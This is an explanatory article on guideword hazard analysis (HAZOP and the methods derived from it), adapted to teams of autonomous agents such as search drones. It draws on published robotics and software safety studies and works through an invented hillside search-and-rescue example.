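# HazTOPS-style guideword hazard analysis for teams of autonomous agents that face adversaries

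## What is guideword hazard analysis, and what does the name HazTOPS refer to?

Guideword hazard analysis is a way of searching a design for dangers before anyone builds or runs it. A group states what each part of the design should do, then combines a guideword such as No, More, Less or Part of with a property of that part. Each combination describes an imagined departure from the design, such as no flow in a pipe or more pressure in a tank. The group then asks what could cause the departure and what harm could follow. The best-known form is HAZOP (hazard and operability study), which came out of the British chemical industry in the 1960s.

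As of December 2026, four web searches and one search of a preprint archive had found no paper, standard or manual that describes a method called HazTOPS. Here, the name refers to HAZOP and the methods that engineers have derived from it or developed alongside it for software, robots and teams of agents.

### Why engineers look for hazards before building

Early aircraft builders improved their designs by flying them, fixing whatever fault caused a crash, and flying again. In *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, a doctoral thesis from the University of York, Pumfrey (1999) calls this "fly-fix-fly" and argues that computers controlling aircraft, railways or nuclear plants cannot be developed this way, because a single accident may do too much damage.

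Looking for hazards early also leaves more ways to deal with them. The gas that escaped at Bhopal in 1984 and killed more than 1,750 people was methyl isocyanate, an intermediate product in making pesticides. Pumfrey points out that a plant can make the same products from the same raw materials without producing that gas if the designers change the order of the reactions. This change is easy to make on a flow sheet but very hard to make once the factory is built. Safety engineers therefore prefer to eliminate a hazard. If they cannot, they make it less likely or reduce its effects, then add alarms, and rely on procedures only as a last resort.

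A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions in its surroundings. *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023) has the analyst assume the worst about those surroundings, so a fuel leak counts as a hazard whether or not there is a spark nearby. If the fuel caught fire, the fire would be the accident. A hazard can also exist when nothing is broken, as when two aircraft in perfect working order are on converging courses.

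The design intent is what a part of the system, or an interaction, should do. An attribute is the property being examined, such as flow, temperature or the timing of a message (chemical engineers usually say "parameter"). A guideword is a short prompt that an analyst joins to an attribute, and a deviation is the resulting departure from the design intent. *Risk Assessment*, a set of lecture slides by Haugen and Rausand from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives this as a formula: guideword + parameter → deviation.

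### From ICI to an international standard

HAZOP began at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a major British chemical company. According to ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, ICI compared how its divisions reviewed new plant and concluded that a review's quality depended too heavily on who was on the team. It asked its specialists in work methods for a formal technique that ordinary engineers could use. In 1963 three people spent three days a week for four months on the design of a new phenol plant. They first asked what alternatives there were to each feature, and later asked instead how each feature might deviate from its purpose.

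The technique spread after the 1974 disaster at the Flixborough chemical works, in which 28 people died. Oil companies adopted it next, then the food and water industries, which used it more to look for contamination than for explosions. ICI and the Chemical Industries Association published the first guide in 1977. The International Electrotechnical Commission issued its standard for such studies, IEC 61882, in 2001 and revised it in 2016. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) cites the 2001 edition.

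### How a study runs

A study needs a drawing to work from. For a chemical plant, this is the piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows the vessels, pipes, pumps and valves. Haugen and Rausand recommend starting as early as possible, while the study can still influence the design, but a HAZOP also needs a fairly complete design to examine. In practice, most studies are a final check on the detailed drawings.

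About six people take part. Pumfrey lists the designers, the engineers who will install and start up the plant, operators and maintenance staff, at least one outside expert, a leader and a recorder. They divide the plant into sections, choose one part, typically a length of pipe, and state its design intent, using numbers where they can. They then pick an attribute, apply the first guideword, and ask whether the resulting deviation makes sense. If it does, they identify its causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and agree on any further action and who will carry it out. They repeat this for each remaining guideword, then for each attribute, then for each part. The exercise covers start-up, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running.

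ASEMS Online gives a worked example in which a tanker refuels a ship at sea. The part under study is the line between the two vessels, with its hose, pump, filter and hand valves. The design intent is to move fuel to the ship's tank at 500 litres per minute. One row of the worksheet is shown below.

| Guideword and attribute | Cause | Consequences | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No + flow | Hand valve on the pump inlet is closed | No fuel moves; the pump runs dry, may suffer damage and may leak into the sea; possible fire if there is an ignition source | Operators' knowledge and training; a local stop button | Fit a cut-out that stops the pump when it runs dry |

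A deviation can have several causes. The refuelling worksheet lists two more for "no flow", a closed outlet valve and a blocked filter. One action can also address several causes. In an example Pumfrey adapts from Trevor Kletz, an ICI safety adviser who did much to spread the method, a reactor may lose its feed because the storage area has run out of hydrocarbon or because a pump has failed. One low-level alarm on the settling tank warns of either problem.

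Pumfrey counts a deviation as a safety problem only if it has both a plausible cause and a hazardous effect. The group also records the deviations it sets aside, with its reasons, so that later readers can see what it considered and challenge the reasoning. This produces long documents and tires the experts; Haugen and Rausand limit a session to two hours. The method also still depends on the leader's skill and the team's knowledge, which is the weakness ICI set out to cure and the first disadvantage of the method that ASEMS Online lists.

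The same guidance notes that HAZOP concentrates on single failures and may miss combinations of events. Pumfrey writes, less starkly, that the group starts from one deviation at a time but should consider other contributing factors when it traces the effects. Either way, the group finds a harmful pair of deviations only if someone thinks of the second while discussing the first.

### The seven guidewords

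The basic list has been stable for decades. The meanings below follow Haugen and Rausand, and the examples follow Pumfrey.

| Guideword | Standard meaning | Example in a chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| No | None of the design intent is achieved | No forward flow when there should be |
| More | Quantitative increase in a parameter | Higher pressure, flow rate or temperature |
| Less | Quantitative decrease in a parameter | Lower pressure, flow rate or temperature |
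| As well as | An additional activity occurs | Impurities in the flow, such as air, water or oil |
| Part of | Only some of the design intent is achieved | One component of a mixture is missing |
| Reverse | The logical opposite of the design intent occurs | Flow runs backwards |
| Other than | Complete substitution: another activity takes place | Plant is in start-up, shutdown or maintenance |

Two pairs in this list are easy to confuse. More and As well as both describe an excess, but More concerns quantity (too much of the right liquid) while As well as concerns kind (the right liquid with oil in it). Less and Part of differ in the same way. Less applies when a mixture arrives at half the proper rate with every ingredient present, and Part of applies when it arrives at the full rate with one ingredient missing. Other than covers anything the first six words don't suggest, so it needs the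 most careful interpretation. Many studies add words for time and place, such as early, late, before, after and where else. Analysts who apply the list to agents have to reinterpret it, since a message has no pressure or temperature.

Guidewords prompt discussion, but they are a poor way to classify failures. Haugen and Rausand put a burst pipe under "no flow", while ASEMS Online puts a ruptured hose under "more flow". Both are reasonable, because fuel stops arriving beyond the break and pours out at it. The team needs to think of the rupture, whichever guideword prompts it. The choice of guidewords still affects the outcome. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* warns of questionable results when there are too many or too few guidewords, or when the boundary of the study is too wide or too vague.

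A HAZOP usually begins with what passes between a system's components, whereas most safety techniques begin with the components and how each might fail. This explains much of HAZOP's later spread to other fields, because something always passes between components, whether the system is a refinery, a computer program or a team.

### From pipes to software

In software, the flow is information. In the early 1990s, several groups proposed versions of HAZOP for computers, some with shorter guideword lists such as No, More, Less and Wrong. Pumfrey's version, Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), treats each transmission of information as a service that should deliver a particular value at a particular time. Its five guidewords describe how this can fail: Omission (nothing arrives), Commission (something arrives that nobody needed), Early, Late and Value (the content is wrong).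 The analyst works backwards from the system's outputs to its inputs, so that each new deviation can be linked to effects already recorded. Before applying any guideword, the analyst also checks that the intended behaviour is safe, because the specification may be wrong.

A draft of the UK Ministry of Defence's safety management standard named HAZOP as a technique that a defence project might have to use, but no suitable guidance existed for systems containing computers. The ministry set up a working group, which produced Defence Standard 00-58, published in 1996. Pumfrey commented on the drafts, and the standard includes many of the ideas behind SHARD.

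Trials of SHARD at British Aerospace gave mixed results. In one, a five-person team following the draft standard's rules for meetings examined an aircraft subsystem that handled tests and maintenance data. In two days the team analysed only seven information flows, but for those flows it found every safety-related failure contained in an earlier analysis by another method. It also confirmed a suspected hazard that the earlier analysis had not described. The comparison is weak evidence, since some of the same people had worked on both. The team disliked the detailed table of guidewords that Pumfrey had tailored to the design notation and asked for a few general words it could interpret freely, so SHARD adopted a short list. In a separate trial at Airbus, the analysis revealed a problem that the project's own engineers had not discovered until they tested the hardware. The analysis cost less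 than a twenty-fifth of the redesign that followed, though Pumfrey warns that this single lucky find distorts the figure. The trials dealt with malfunctions and design errors, not adversaries.

A later trial, on a system with two controllers that exchanged messages, led to a distinction that applies to every method in the family. Possible deviations are all the ways the system can depart from its intent, and only a perfect observer would know them all. Suggested deviations are those that the guidewords bring to mind. Some suggested deviations are impossible, and considering them wastes time. The guidewords also miss some possible deviations, which is more serious because nothing in the worksheet reveals the omission.

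### Agents, teams and adversaries

An agent is a machine, program or person that observes, decides and acts, whereas a pump makes no decisions. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article from the Australian Army Research Centre, sets three conditions for agency: acting independently, reacting to the environment and pursuing an identified goal.

A team is a set of agents that depend on one another to reach a common goal. The analyst partly chooses where one agent ends and the next begins. The article gives the example of drones mapping a large area. If each drone has its own strip, losing one leaves a hole in the map, so it makes sense to treat them as separate agents. If the remaining drones divide up the missing strip, the swarm behaves more like a single agent. In a guideword study, this choice determines what counts as a part and whose intent the study group has to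 write down.

An interaction is anything one agent does that another can observe or that affects another, whether or not anyone designed it. Two vehicles that swerve into the same gap are interacting, even though they have exchanged no messages. Each may have followed its own rules correctly. The danger here is an emergent hazard, which arises from the interaction of agents and can't be attributed to one agent alone.

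An adversary is an agent outside the team that gains when the team fails and chooses its actions accordingly. A storm can cut a radio link as thoroughly as a jammer can, but an adversary can choose when to jam it. An ordinary study assumes there is no adversary. The refuelling worksheet, for example, rates a blocked filter as unlikely because the fuel is clean, which is valid only if nobody wants to block the filter.

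### Other members of the family

Some methods derived from HAZOP stay close to the original. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) adapts the procedure to systems with machine-learning components. HAZOP–UML applies it to robots that work with people, and replaces the piping diagram with diagrams in UML, a standard software engineering notation.

Others keep the systematic prompts but drop the seven words. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) diagram who does what in a team of one person and one machine. They apply a fixed set of questions at every point where the output of one becomes an observation for the other. Some questions concern how accurate the machine's output is, how much it varies when the input stays the same, and how much it changes when the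 input changes slightly. Another concerns whether the person will use the output as the designer intended, or misuse, abuse or ignore it. In their invented example, an AI system recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. By asking about small changes in input, the analyst finds that the recommendation could keep changing. The analyst then traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects, much as a HAZOP team would. The example is an illustration, and Larwood and colleagues have not tested whether the questions find more hazards than other methods do. It includes no adversary, and they list security among the sets of questions still to be developed.

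System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a related method for finding hazards in control actions and feedback instead of in deviations of a flow. Simonsen and Berby of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment have applied an extension of it, STPA-Coordination, to missions with several drones.

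## What do No, More, Less and Part of mean for a team of agents?

A chemical engineer applies the guidewords to flow, pressure and temperature. A team of agents has none of these, and the HAZOP standard does not supply replacements. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) points out that the standard has no guidewords for the tasks of an automated vehicle. The analyst therefore has to decide which properties of a team can depart from the design intent before applying guidewords to them.

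Six properties cover most of what a team does. A message carries information from a sender to one or more recipients. A task is a piece of work with a beginning and an end. A role is a standing responsibility, such as coordinating the others, that an agent keeps from one task to the next. A decision is a choice between courses of action. Timing is when events happen, either by the clock or relative to each other. The sixth property is the number of agents, which matters because a plan that is safe for five agents may not be safe for six.

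The tables below use an invented team of five drones searching a hillside for a missing walker. One drone coordinates the search and assigns each of the other four a strip of ground. A rescue helicopter may arrive at any time, and the coordinator must then warn the others to keep clear. The example has no adversary. A dash marks a meaningless combination, with the reason beside it.

| Attribute | No | More | Less | Part of |
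|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | No drone receives the helicopter warning | The coordinator repeats the warning so often that it crowds out position reports | Drones report their positions every ten seconds instead of every second | Three of the four drones receive the warning |
| Task | Nobody searches strip 3 | A drone flies past the end of its strip into the next one | A drone makes one pass over its strip instead of two | A drone flies its whole strip with the heat camera off |
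| Role | No drone coordinates | Two drones both act as coordinator | — (fewer than one coordinator is No) | The coordinator hands out strips but does not track which ones are finished |
| Decision | A drone sees a possible walker and hovers without choosing what to do | A drone switches between two plans every few seconds | A drone rarely reviews its plan and misses a change in the wind | A drone decides to descend for a closer look, but nobody decides who will finish its strip |
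| Timing | — (an event that never happens is No message or No task) | Too much time passes between one drone leaving and its replacement arriving | Two drones cross the same ridge too close together | Two drones change height at the agreed moment and two do not |
| Number of agents | No drone takes off | Six drones take off where the plan allows for five | One drone lands with a flat battery and four remain | — (a smaller number is Less; a missing specialist is a missing role) |

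| Attribute | As well as | Reverse | Other than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | The warning arrives together with an old one that no longer applies | A searching drone sends orders to the coordinator | The warning gives the wrong area |
| Task | A drone searches its strip and also relays radio traffic, which drains its battery | A drone flies its strip from the wrong end, towards its neighbour | A drone searches strip 4 instead of strip 3 |
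| Role | The coordinator also takes a strip and answers calls late | The coordinator follows a drone that it should direct | The drone that should relay radio traffic joins the search |
| Decision | A drone decides to descend and also tells its neighbours to follow | A drone moves away from a sighting that it should approach | A drone lands when it should circle |
| Timing | A drone reports its strip clear at the right moment and also once before finishing | The second drone enters a narrow valley before the first | — (a wrong time is either early or late) |
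| Number of agents | A news crew's drone joins the five | — (a number has no opposite) | Five drones without heat cameras arrive in place of five with them |

Where the dashes go depends on the team. If the search needed three relay drones, losing one would be a sensible case of Less for that role. Part of can apply to a team's timing when only some of the agents are on time, though it means little for the timing of a single event, since a moment has no parts.

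### No, More and Less

No is the simplest guideword, but it can mean several things in a team. The helicopter warning may fail because the coordinator never sends it, or because the coordinator sends it and the radio loses it. The analyst should record these faults separately, because better software might fix the first while the second might need a second radio. No can also describe a gap between agents that are all working properly. If each drone treats strip 3 as another drone's job, none of them searches it, and their own checks find no internal fault.

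The analyst must apply the guideword More to a specific quantity. "More messages" can mean that an agent sends messages more often, sends them to more recipients or puts higher values in them, and each has different effects. Duplication is common in teams. For example, two coordinators may each give a drone sensible orders that are dangerous if the drone obeys both.

The guideword Less usually applies to how often something happens or how much of it there is. When two drones close on each other at 20 metres per second, the gap between them shrinks by 20 metres between position reports if they report every second, and by 200 metres if they report every ten seconds. Nothing has broken, and every report is correct when the drone sends it.

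One important case, a message that reaches only some of its recipients, fits both Less and Part of. HAZOP-UML, the version of HAZOP for robots that work with people, puts it under Less, as a message to fewer recipients than intended. Part of is more useful when it matters which recipient is missing. An analyst who knows only that three of four drones received the message can't tell whether the fourth is the one under the helicopter.

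### Why Part of is harder to detect than No

A receiver can detect No, a missing message, if it knows when to expect one. In a HAZOP–UML study of a robotic walking frame, the analyst recommended that the robot send a regular signal, or heartbeat, to the medical staff's control panel. If the signal stopped, the panel would sound an alarm. A one-off warning, such as one about a helicopter, is harder to monitor because the drones also receive no warning when there is no helicopter.

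A "Part of" failure can look like success because some of the team responds correctly. Suppose that three of the four drones receive the helicopter warning, acknowledge it and move away. The fourth keeps searching and sending its heartbeat, because nothing inside it has failed. It cannot report the loss of a message that it did not know about. The coordinator can find the fault only by checking the acknowledgements against a list of every drone that should have replied. Partial failure can also happen in more ways than total failure. There are fourteen ways for a message to reach some of the four drones and miss others, compared with one way to miss them all.

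A partial handover causes similar trouble. Suppose a drone with a low battery passes its strip to another drone. It sends the map but not the list of gullies it has yet to check. Both drones record the handover as complete, and the second later reports the strip clear. If nothing had arrived, the second drone would have had no strip to search and might have asked for one. A count of the items in the handover would expose the loss, but only if the designers had included one.

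Engineers who run large computing services have met the same problem. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, attribute major breakdowns in cloud systems mostly to subtle faults rather than to components that stop cleanly. They argue that a key feature of these faults is "differential observability", meaning that applications suffer from a fault that the system's failure detectors may not notice. Li and Huang (2024), in a later talk also titled *Gray Failure*, repeat the argument with cases from Microsoft's Azure service. The evidence in both comes from faults in data centres, not from teams of agents or from attacks. The mechanism still applies to the drones, because a heartbeat shows that a drone is running but not that it has the latest warning.

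A drone show in Orlando, Florida, went wrong in a similar way in December 2024. According to the preliminary report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), about five of the 500 drones did not accept the launch data at first. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi and restarted the whole fleet. Every drone then showed green except two, which the crew removed. The layers of drones rose unevenly at lift-off. The crew had not sent the file with the final flight paths, and the centre of the show was out of alignment. Drones collided and fell into the crowd, and a seven-year-old boy needed surgery, according to ABC News' *FAA probes holiday drone show accident that injured a boy in Florida*.

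The missing file on its own is a No deviation, but the launch preparations as a whole are a Part of deviation, because the crew had completed many of the steps and the status lights reflected those. An analyst who treats "prepare the fleet" as an indivisible task is unlikely to think of the Part of deviation.

### How HAZOP–UML derives its attributes

The six attributes above are a matter of judgement. Jérémie Guiochet's *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* instead takes attributes from three kinds of design diagram. A use case describes a service that the robot provides, such as helping a patient to stand up, along with its preconditions (what must be true beforehand), postconditions (afterwards) and invariants (throughout). A sequence diagram shows, in order, the messages between the robot and the people around it, which may be gestures, button presses or pushes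 on a handle. A state machine shows the robot's operating modes and the events that move it between them.

| Diagram | Attribute | Guidewords | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use case | Preconditions, postconditions and invariants | No, Other than, As well as, Part of, Early, Late | Part of: the robot checks only some of the conditions |
| Sequence | Order of messages | No, Other than, As well as, More than, Less than, Before, After, Part of, Reverse | Part of: the sender sends only some of a set of messages |
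| Sequence | Timing | As well as, Early, Later | As well as: a message goes out at the right time and also at a wrong one |
| Sequence | Sender and receiver | No, Other than, As well as, Reverse, More, Less | No: a message goes out but never arrives |
| Sequence | Condition for sending | No, Other than, As well as, Part of, Late | Other than: the sender takes a false condition to be true |
| Sequence | Contents (arguments) | No, More, Less, As well as, Part of, Other than | Part of: some values are missing |
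| State machine | Destination state | Other than | The robot enters the wrong mode |
| State machine | Transition | No, Never | Never: the event that should trigger the change does not occur |
| State machine | Event | No, Other than | No: the mode changes although the event has not occurred |
| State machine | Condition | No, Other than, As well as, Part of, Early, Late | Early: the robot checks the condition too soon |
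| State machine | Action | No, Other than, As well as, Part of, Early, Late, More, Less | Part of: the mode changes but the robot completes only some of the action |

The analyst works through every combination of guideword and condition, as in any HAZOP, but records a deviation's effect on the service separately from its effect in the real world. The use case for standing up has nine conditions, so six guidewords give 54 possible deviations. One precondition is that the robot is in front of the patient. Applying No to this precondition gives a deviation in which the patient tries to stand while the robot is out of position. The patient may then fall.

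Guiochet reports trials on three robots, each named after its research project. MIRAS is the walking frame, which helps elderly patients stand, walk and sit. PHRIENDS and SAPHARI are mobile robots with arms that work near people in factories. One trained analyst did most of the work on each robot, a colleague revised it and the project's experts checked the results. Each study took less than half a month of one person's time. The table combines the results from use cases and sequence diagrams.

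| | PHRIENDS | MIRAS | SAPHARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviations considered | 1,694 | 993 | 2,520 |
| Deviations to which the analyst could give a meaning | 768 | 297 | 152 |
| Of these, deviations that led to a recommendation | 394 | 157 | 86 |
| Separate hazards | 21 | 16 | 28 |

The share of meaningful deviations fell from 45% for PHRIENDS to 6% for SAPHARI, yet SAPHARI had the longest list of hazards. The length of a worksheet is therefore a poor guide to how many hazards it contains. Because the robots and analysts differed, the figures cannot be used to tell which guidewords work best. For MIRAS, the analyst also examined the state machine and considered another 215 deviations. Of these, 161 led to recommendations, but none revealed a hazard not already found using the other two diagrams.

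A workshop of robot experts and a safety analyst had separately found six of the 16 MIRAS hazards. HAZOP–UML found the same six and ten more, including the risk of the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency. The comparison does not show how many hazards both missed, and Guiochet accepts that no single technique finds them all.

For teams, the guidewords that the PHRIENDS analyst did not use are the most informative. For message order, the analyst found a meaning for No in 75 of the 91 messages and for Reverse in 43. The guidewords for sender and receiver did not apply because the study covered one robot and one person. The analyst also set aside Part of for sets of messages, because the diagrams did not break messages down finely enough, and Less than, because the diagrams specified no frequencies. Part of did work for the contents of messages, with 31 meaningful deviations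 out of 95. Guiochet kept the unused guidewords for other systems and expected those for sender and receiver to help when a robot communicates with other robots. The trials therefore support the method for one robot and the people near it, but they did not include an adversary or test the guideword entries that a team needs most.

### Encounters outside the mission

Guiochet also notes that the diagrams and worksheets do not record the surroundings, such as whether the light is good. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) reports the same difficulty at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, where a group spent six sessions applying the guidewords of SHARD, the York method for software, to the design of a robot waiter. The guidewords helped the group find errors inside the robot but not imagine what it might encounter. The harm often depended on what the robot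 encountered, since a robot that crosses a room too fast may knock over a chair or hit a child.

The group separated mission tasks, such as fetching a drink, from the non-mission tasks a robot must perform to survive in a café without hurting anyone. They expect non-mission tasks to make up most of an autonomous robot's tasks. A study that starts from the list of mission tasks can miss nearly all of the non-mission ones.

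Their alternative, Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis, begins with the place where the robot will work. The analyst lists what is there under three headings: environmental features, such as floors and lighting; obstacles and simple objects, sorted by shape into points, lines, surfaces and volumes; and agents, which include automatic machines, other robots, animals and people. The analyst then describes how the robot should interact with each item and applies the prompts "failure to interact", "too little interaction" and "too much interaction". For example, a search-and-rescue robot should approach a burning room, but it may fail to find the fire, stop too far away or drive into the flames.

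Dogramadzi and colleagues tried the survey on three designs. Four people spent less than two hours on the robot waiter and produced many safety requirements, but they needed help from the method's developers to complete the worksheet. The work on a search-and-rescue robot suffered because nobody involved had enough experience of rescue work to judge the hazards with confidence. The most extensive trial was a master's project on a robot that guides elderly people through a care home. Its list of agents included cleaning robots, other guide robots, pets, and children who might play with the robot. The student brainstormed the list without surveying a care home. The closest the list came to an adversary was the playing children, whose misuse it describes as deliberate but not malicious. The trials show that people can use the prompts, but they don't show how many hazards the prompts miss.

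For a team, the survey's main contribution is to include encounters with other robots, whether or not the robots exchange messages. In the hillside search, it would prompt the analyst to consider the news crew's drone, which is not on any task list.

### Deviations in what an agent perceives and decides

An agent may receive every message and still have a false picture of its surroundings. In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) applied each standard guideword to the cameras and software of driverless vehicles. They kept most of the list, dropped Before and After, and added Intermittent for an object that the software detects, loses and detects again. One of their examples is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The software did not recognise that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact,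 which is a case of Late. It had also reclassified her repeatedly and discarded the history of her movement each time, so it did not correctly predict that she would cross the road.

In a team, No means that every agent misses an obstacle, and Part of means that some agents see it and others do not. Molloy and McDermid define both guidewords as a failure to identify something in the scene, so Part of adds little in their setting. They accept that several of their guidewords overlap.

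Engineers at the University of York have also developed a method for analysing decisions, called Decision Safety Analysis. The analyst marks each point where an autonomous system must choose and lists its options: continue, slow down, take another route or stop. They then combine each option with the true state of the world and with what the system believes. One yes-or-no fact and four options make 16 combinations. A delivery robot is in danger if it approaches a blind corner, believes there is none and continues at full speed. Stopping can be dangerous too, since a vehicle that brakes hard for a cyclist who isn't there may cause a rear-end collision.

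Only decisions with a dangerous outcome go on to a detailed guideword study. For delivery robots in a university building, this process produced 32 safety requirements. A full HAZOP–UML study of the same robots ran to 834 lines and added no requirement for them. The same group carried out both studies, on a single design and without an adversary, so the process may save less work elsewhere.

The group planned to extend the method to several robots, which would require recording what each agent believes. With two drones, a single fact gives eight combinations of truth and belief, and in four of them the drones disagree. A warning that reaches only one drone produces this kind of disagreement, and each drone may then make a decision that is reasonable given what it knows.

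### Guidewords for learned components

Some false beliefs start long before the mission, when people collect and label a component's training data. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues divide a system into three levels and run a separate guideword study on each, a method they call HILLS. The system level covers users, hardware and data transmission. The lifecycle level covers the development of the learned component, from data collection to deployment. The inner level covers the layers of the neural network.

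At the lifecycle level, More and Less refer to the amount of data, and Part of refers to an incomplete structure, definition or setting. If the developers clean only part of the data, some values may lie outside the proper range. HILLS adds the guidewords Wrong, Invalid, Incomplete, Incapable (for data that nobody can label) and Perturbed. Perturbed applies when an outside attacker has altered the data, for example by contaminating the training set. It therefore covers an adversary who attacks a component, but not one who attacks the relations between agents.

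The worked example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock. At the system level, a missing camera signal may cause the deviation "no action", and the current then pushes the vehicle along an erratic path. If the vehicle misidentifies an object, the analyst may trace the error to mislabelled training images at the lifecycle level.

HILLS links the levels partly by matching guidewords, so when analysts find a No at one level, they look for a related No at another. Qi and colleagues concede that the choice of guidewords is subjective and that the links can fail when experts use different words for the same cause. They also sketch a probability model of the links, using invented numbers. Their example demonstrates the procedure on one vehicle and does not measure how many hazards it finds. The lifecycle level is especially important for a team, because drones that share one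 trained model also share its labelling errors. If the model fails to recognise a walker in a red coat, it will fail on every drone.

### Too few guidewords or too many

All these methods alter the standard list, but Guiochet knows of no systematic way to fit guidewords to a new field. The choice depends on the experts who make it. The robot waiter shows the problem with a list that leaves something out. Dogramadzi and colleagues add that a list that looks complete can persuade a manufacturer that the analysis is complete too. At the other extreme, the 834 lines on the delivery robots took a great deal of time and produced no extra requirements for the robots. Molloy and McDermid suggest describing the system at a suitable level of detail and noting when a guideword only repeats an earlier result, as Less may do when No has already covered a deviation.

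Short guideword lists remain popular. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) uses SHARD and warns that the results depend on how creatively the analysts apply its guidewords. *EHAZOP* (2024), an ethical hazard analysis for an assistive robot, uses seven guidewords: More, Less, Early, Late, Opposite, In addition and Never. It defines them relative to what the user expects of the robot, not what the designer intended.

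Neither list contains Part of. An analyst using SHARD can still find that one drone missed the helicopter warning by treating the warning to each drone as a separate flow and applying Omission to each. But an analyst who examines one flow at a time sees only a drone without a warning and misses that the other three have moved while it stayed. Analysts who prefer a short list can cover much of this gap by also asking, for every message and task, what happens if some agents have it and others do not.

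## How can one agent's influence on another be represented?

The guideword tables for the search drones list messages, tasks and roles, but neither they nor a list of the team's parts shows which drone affects which. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook on STPA, describe how an influence that no parts list contained stopped Washington State's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars on a moving ferry have their engines off, so the devices disabled the rental cars on board, even though nothing had broken. Traffic stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

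To look for influences of this sort, an analyst needs a model of who affects whom.

### A graph of agents and interactions

The simplest model is a directed graph, in which each point (node) stands for an agent and each arrow runs from the agent that acts to the agent it affects. Here are some of the arrows in the hillside search.

| From | To | Kind of effect | What passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Drone 2 | Command | Search strip 2; keep clear of the helicopter |
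| Drone 2 | Coordinator | Information | Position; strip finished |
| Helicopter | Coordinator | Information | Time and place of arrival |
| Drone 2 | Drone 3 | Shared surroundings | Turbulent air from its rotors |
| News crew's drone | Drone 2 | Shared surroundings | An obstacle in its path |

One agent's influence on another can be represented as a command, as information, or as an effect carried by their shared surroundings. A command comes from an agent with the authority to direct the other, while information leaves the decision to the receiver. An effect carried by the surroundings requires neither a message nor intent. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) gives the example of an animal whose tracks lead a predator to chase it.

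The three kinds of influence go wrong in different ways. Two commands can conflict, and a drone can refuse one. Information can be false or out of date. No agent records sending turbulent air or acknowledges receiving it, so the coordinator cannot check it against a list the way it can check the helicopter warning.

A chain of arrows represents indirect influence. If the news crew's drone makes drone 2 swerve, and the swerve disturbs drone 3, then the news crew has affected a drone that it never came near. If a chain returns to its starting point, the agents in it influence each other, and a small disturbance may grow or die away as it travels around the loop.

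The analyst applies the guidewords *No*, *Late* and *Other than* to what a single arrow carries, and *Part of* to a group of arrows, such as the four that carry the helicopter warning. For *As well as*, the analyst imagines an arrow that nobody designed. Five drones, a helicopter and a news crew's drone make 42 ordered pairs, and three kinds of effect give 126 possible arrows. The mission plan contains only nine of them (four sets of commands, four sets of reports and the helicopter's message).

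### Linked decision loops

A graph does not show how an agent gets from its inputs to its actions. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who studied dogfights, divided that process into four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. A drone observes when it reads its camera and radio, orients when it fits the new data to its map, decides when it picks a course, and acts when it turns. The turn changes what the drone observes next, so the stages form what military writers call the OODA loop.

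Blaha's *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence* gives the human and the machine separate OODA loops and links them. The loops can run concurrently with only occasional messages between them, as when an unmanned vehicle in contested airspace is out of contact for a long time. They can also be tightly coupled, so that one's actions supply what the other observes, as when an operator knows a satellite only through a screen.

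In both arrangements a message enters the receiver's loop at the observe stage, which separates the delay between sending and receiving from the delay between receiving and acting. Suppose the helicopter warning takes one second to reach a drone, the drone reads its messages every five seconds, and it needs two more seconds to choose a new course. Up to eight seconds can pass before the drone acts on the warning. At 20 metres per second it covers 160 metres in that time, only 20 of them during the radio transmission.

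Larwood and colleagues build a hazard analysis on such loops, in five steps:

1. Draw an activity diagram with a separate lane for each agent, showing its decision stages.
2. Mark every arrow that crosses from one lane to another, and end it at the receiver's observe stage.
3. Apply a general list of failure modes to each of these arrows.
4. Reword each failure mode to suit the application.
5. Trace it back to its causes and forward to its effects.

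The list in step 3 has two parts, called lenses. One covers whether the person uses, misuses, abuses or disuses the output. The other consists of six questions about the machine. The last column below applies them to a drone that reports possible sightings to a human rescuer.

| Property | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable output? | The drone misses half the people it flies over |
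| Bias | Do the unacceptable outputs have a persistent pattern? | It misses people in dark clothing |
| Variability | Does the output stay the same when the same input recurs? | It reports a sighting in only one of two identical images |
| Stability | Does a small change in the input cause a large change in the output? | A slight shadow turns a walker into a rock |
| Uncertainty | How does the machine handle doubtful inputs and report its own confidence? | It reports a blur as firmly as a clear face |
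| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually near the edge of the design conditions? | Slightly thicker mist than in the tests stops all reports |

In the air traffic example, an aircraft unexpectedly asks to land, and the controller and the AI assistant each work out where to fit it into the landing order. The scenario draws on a real incident in December 2023, when an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land it sooner.

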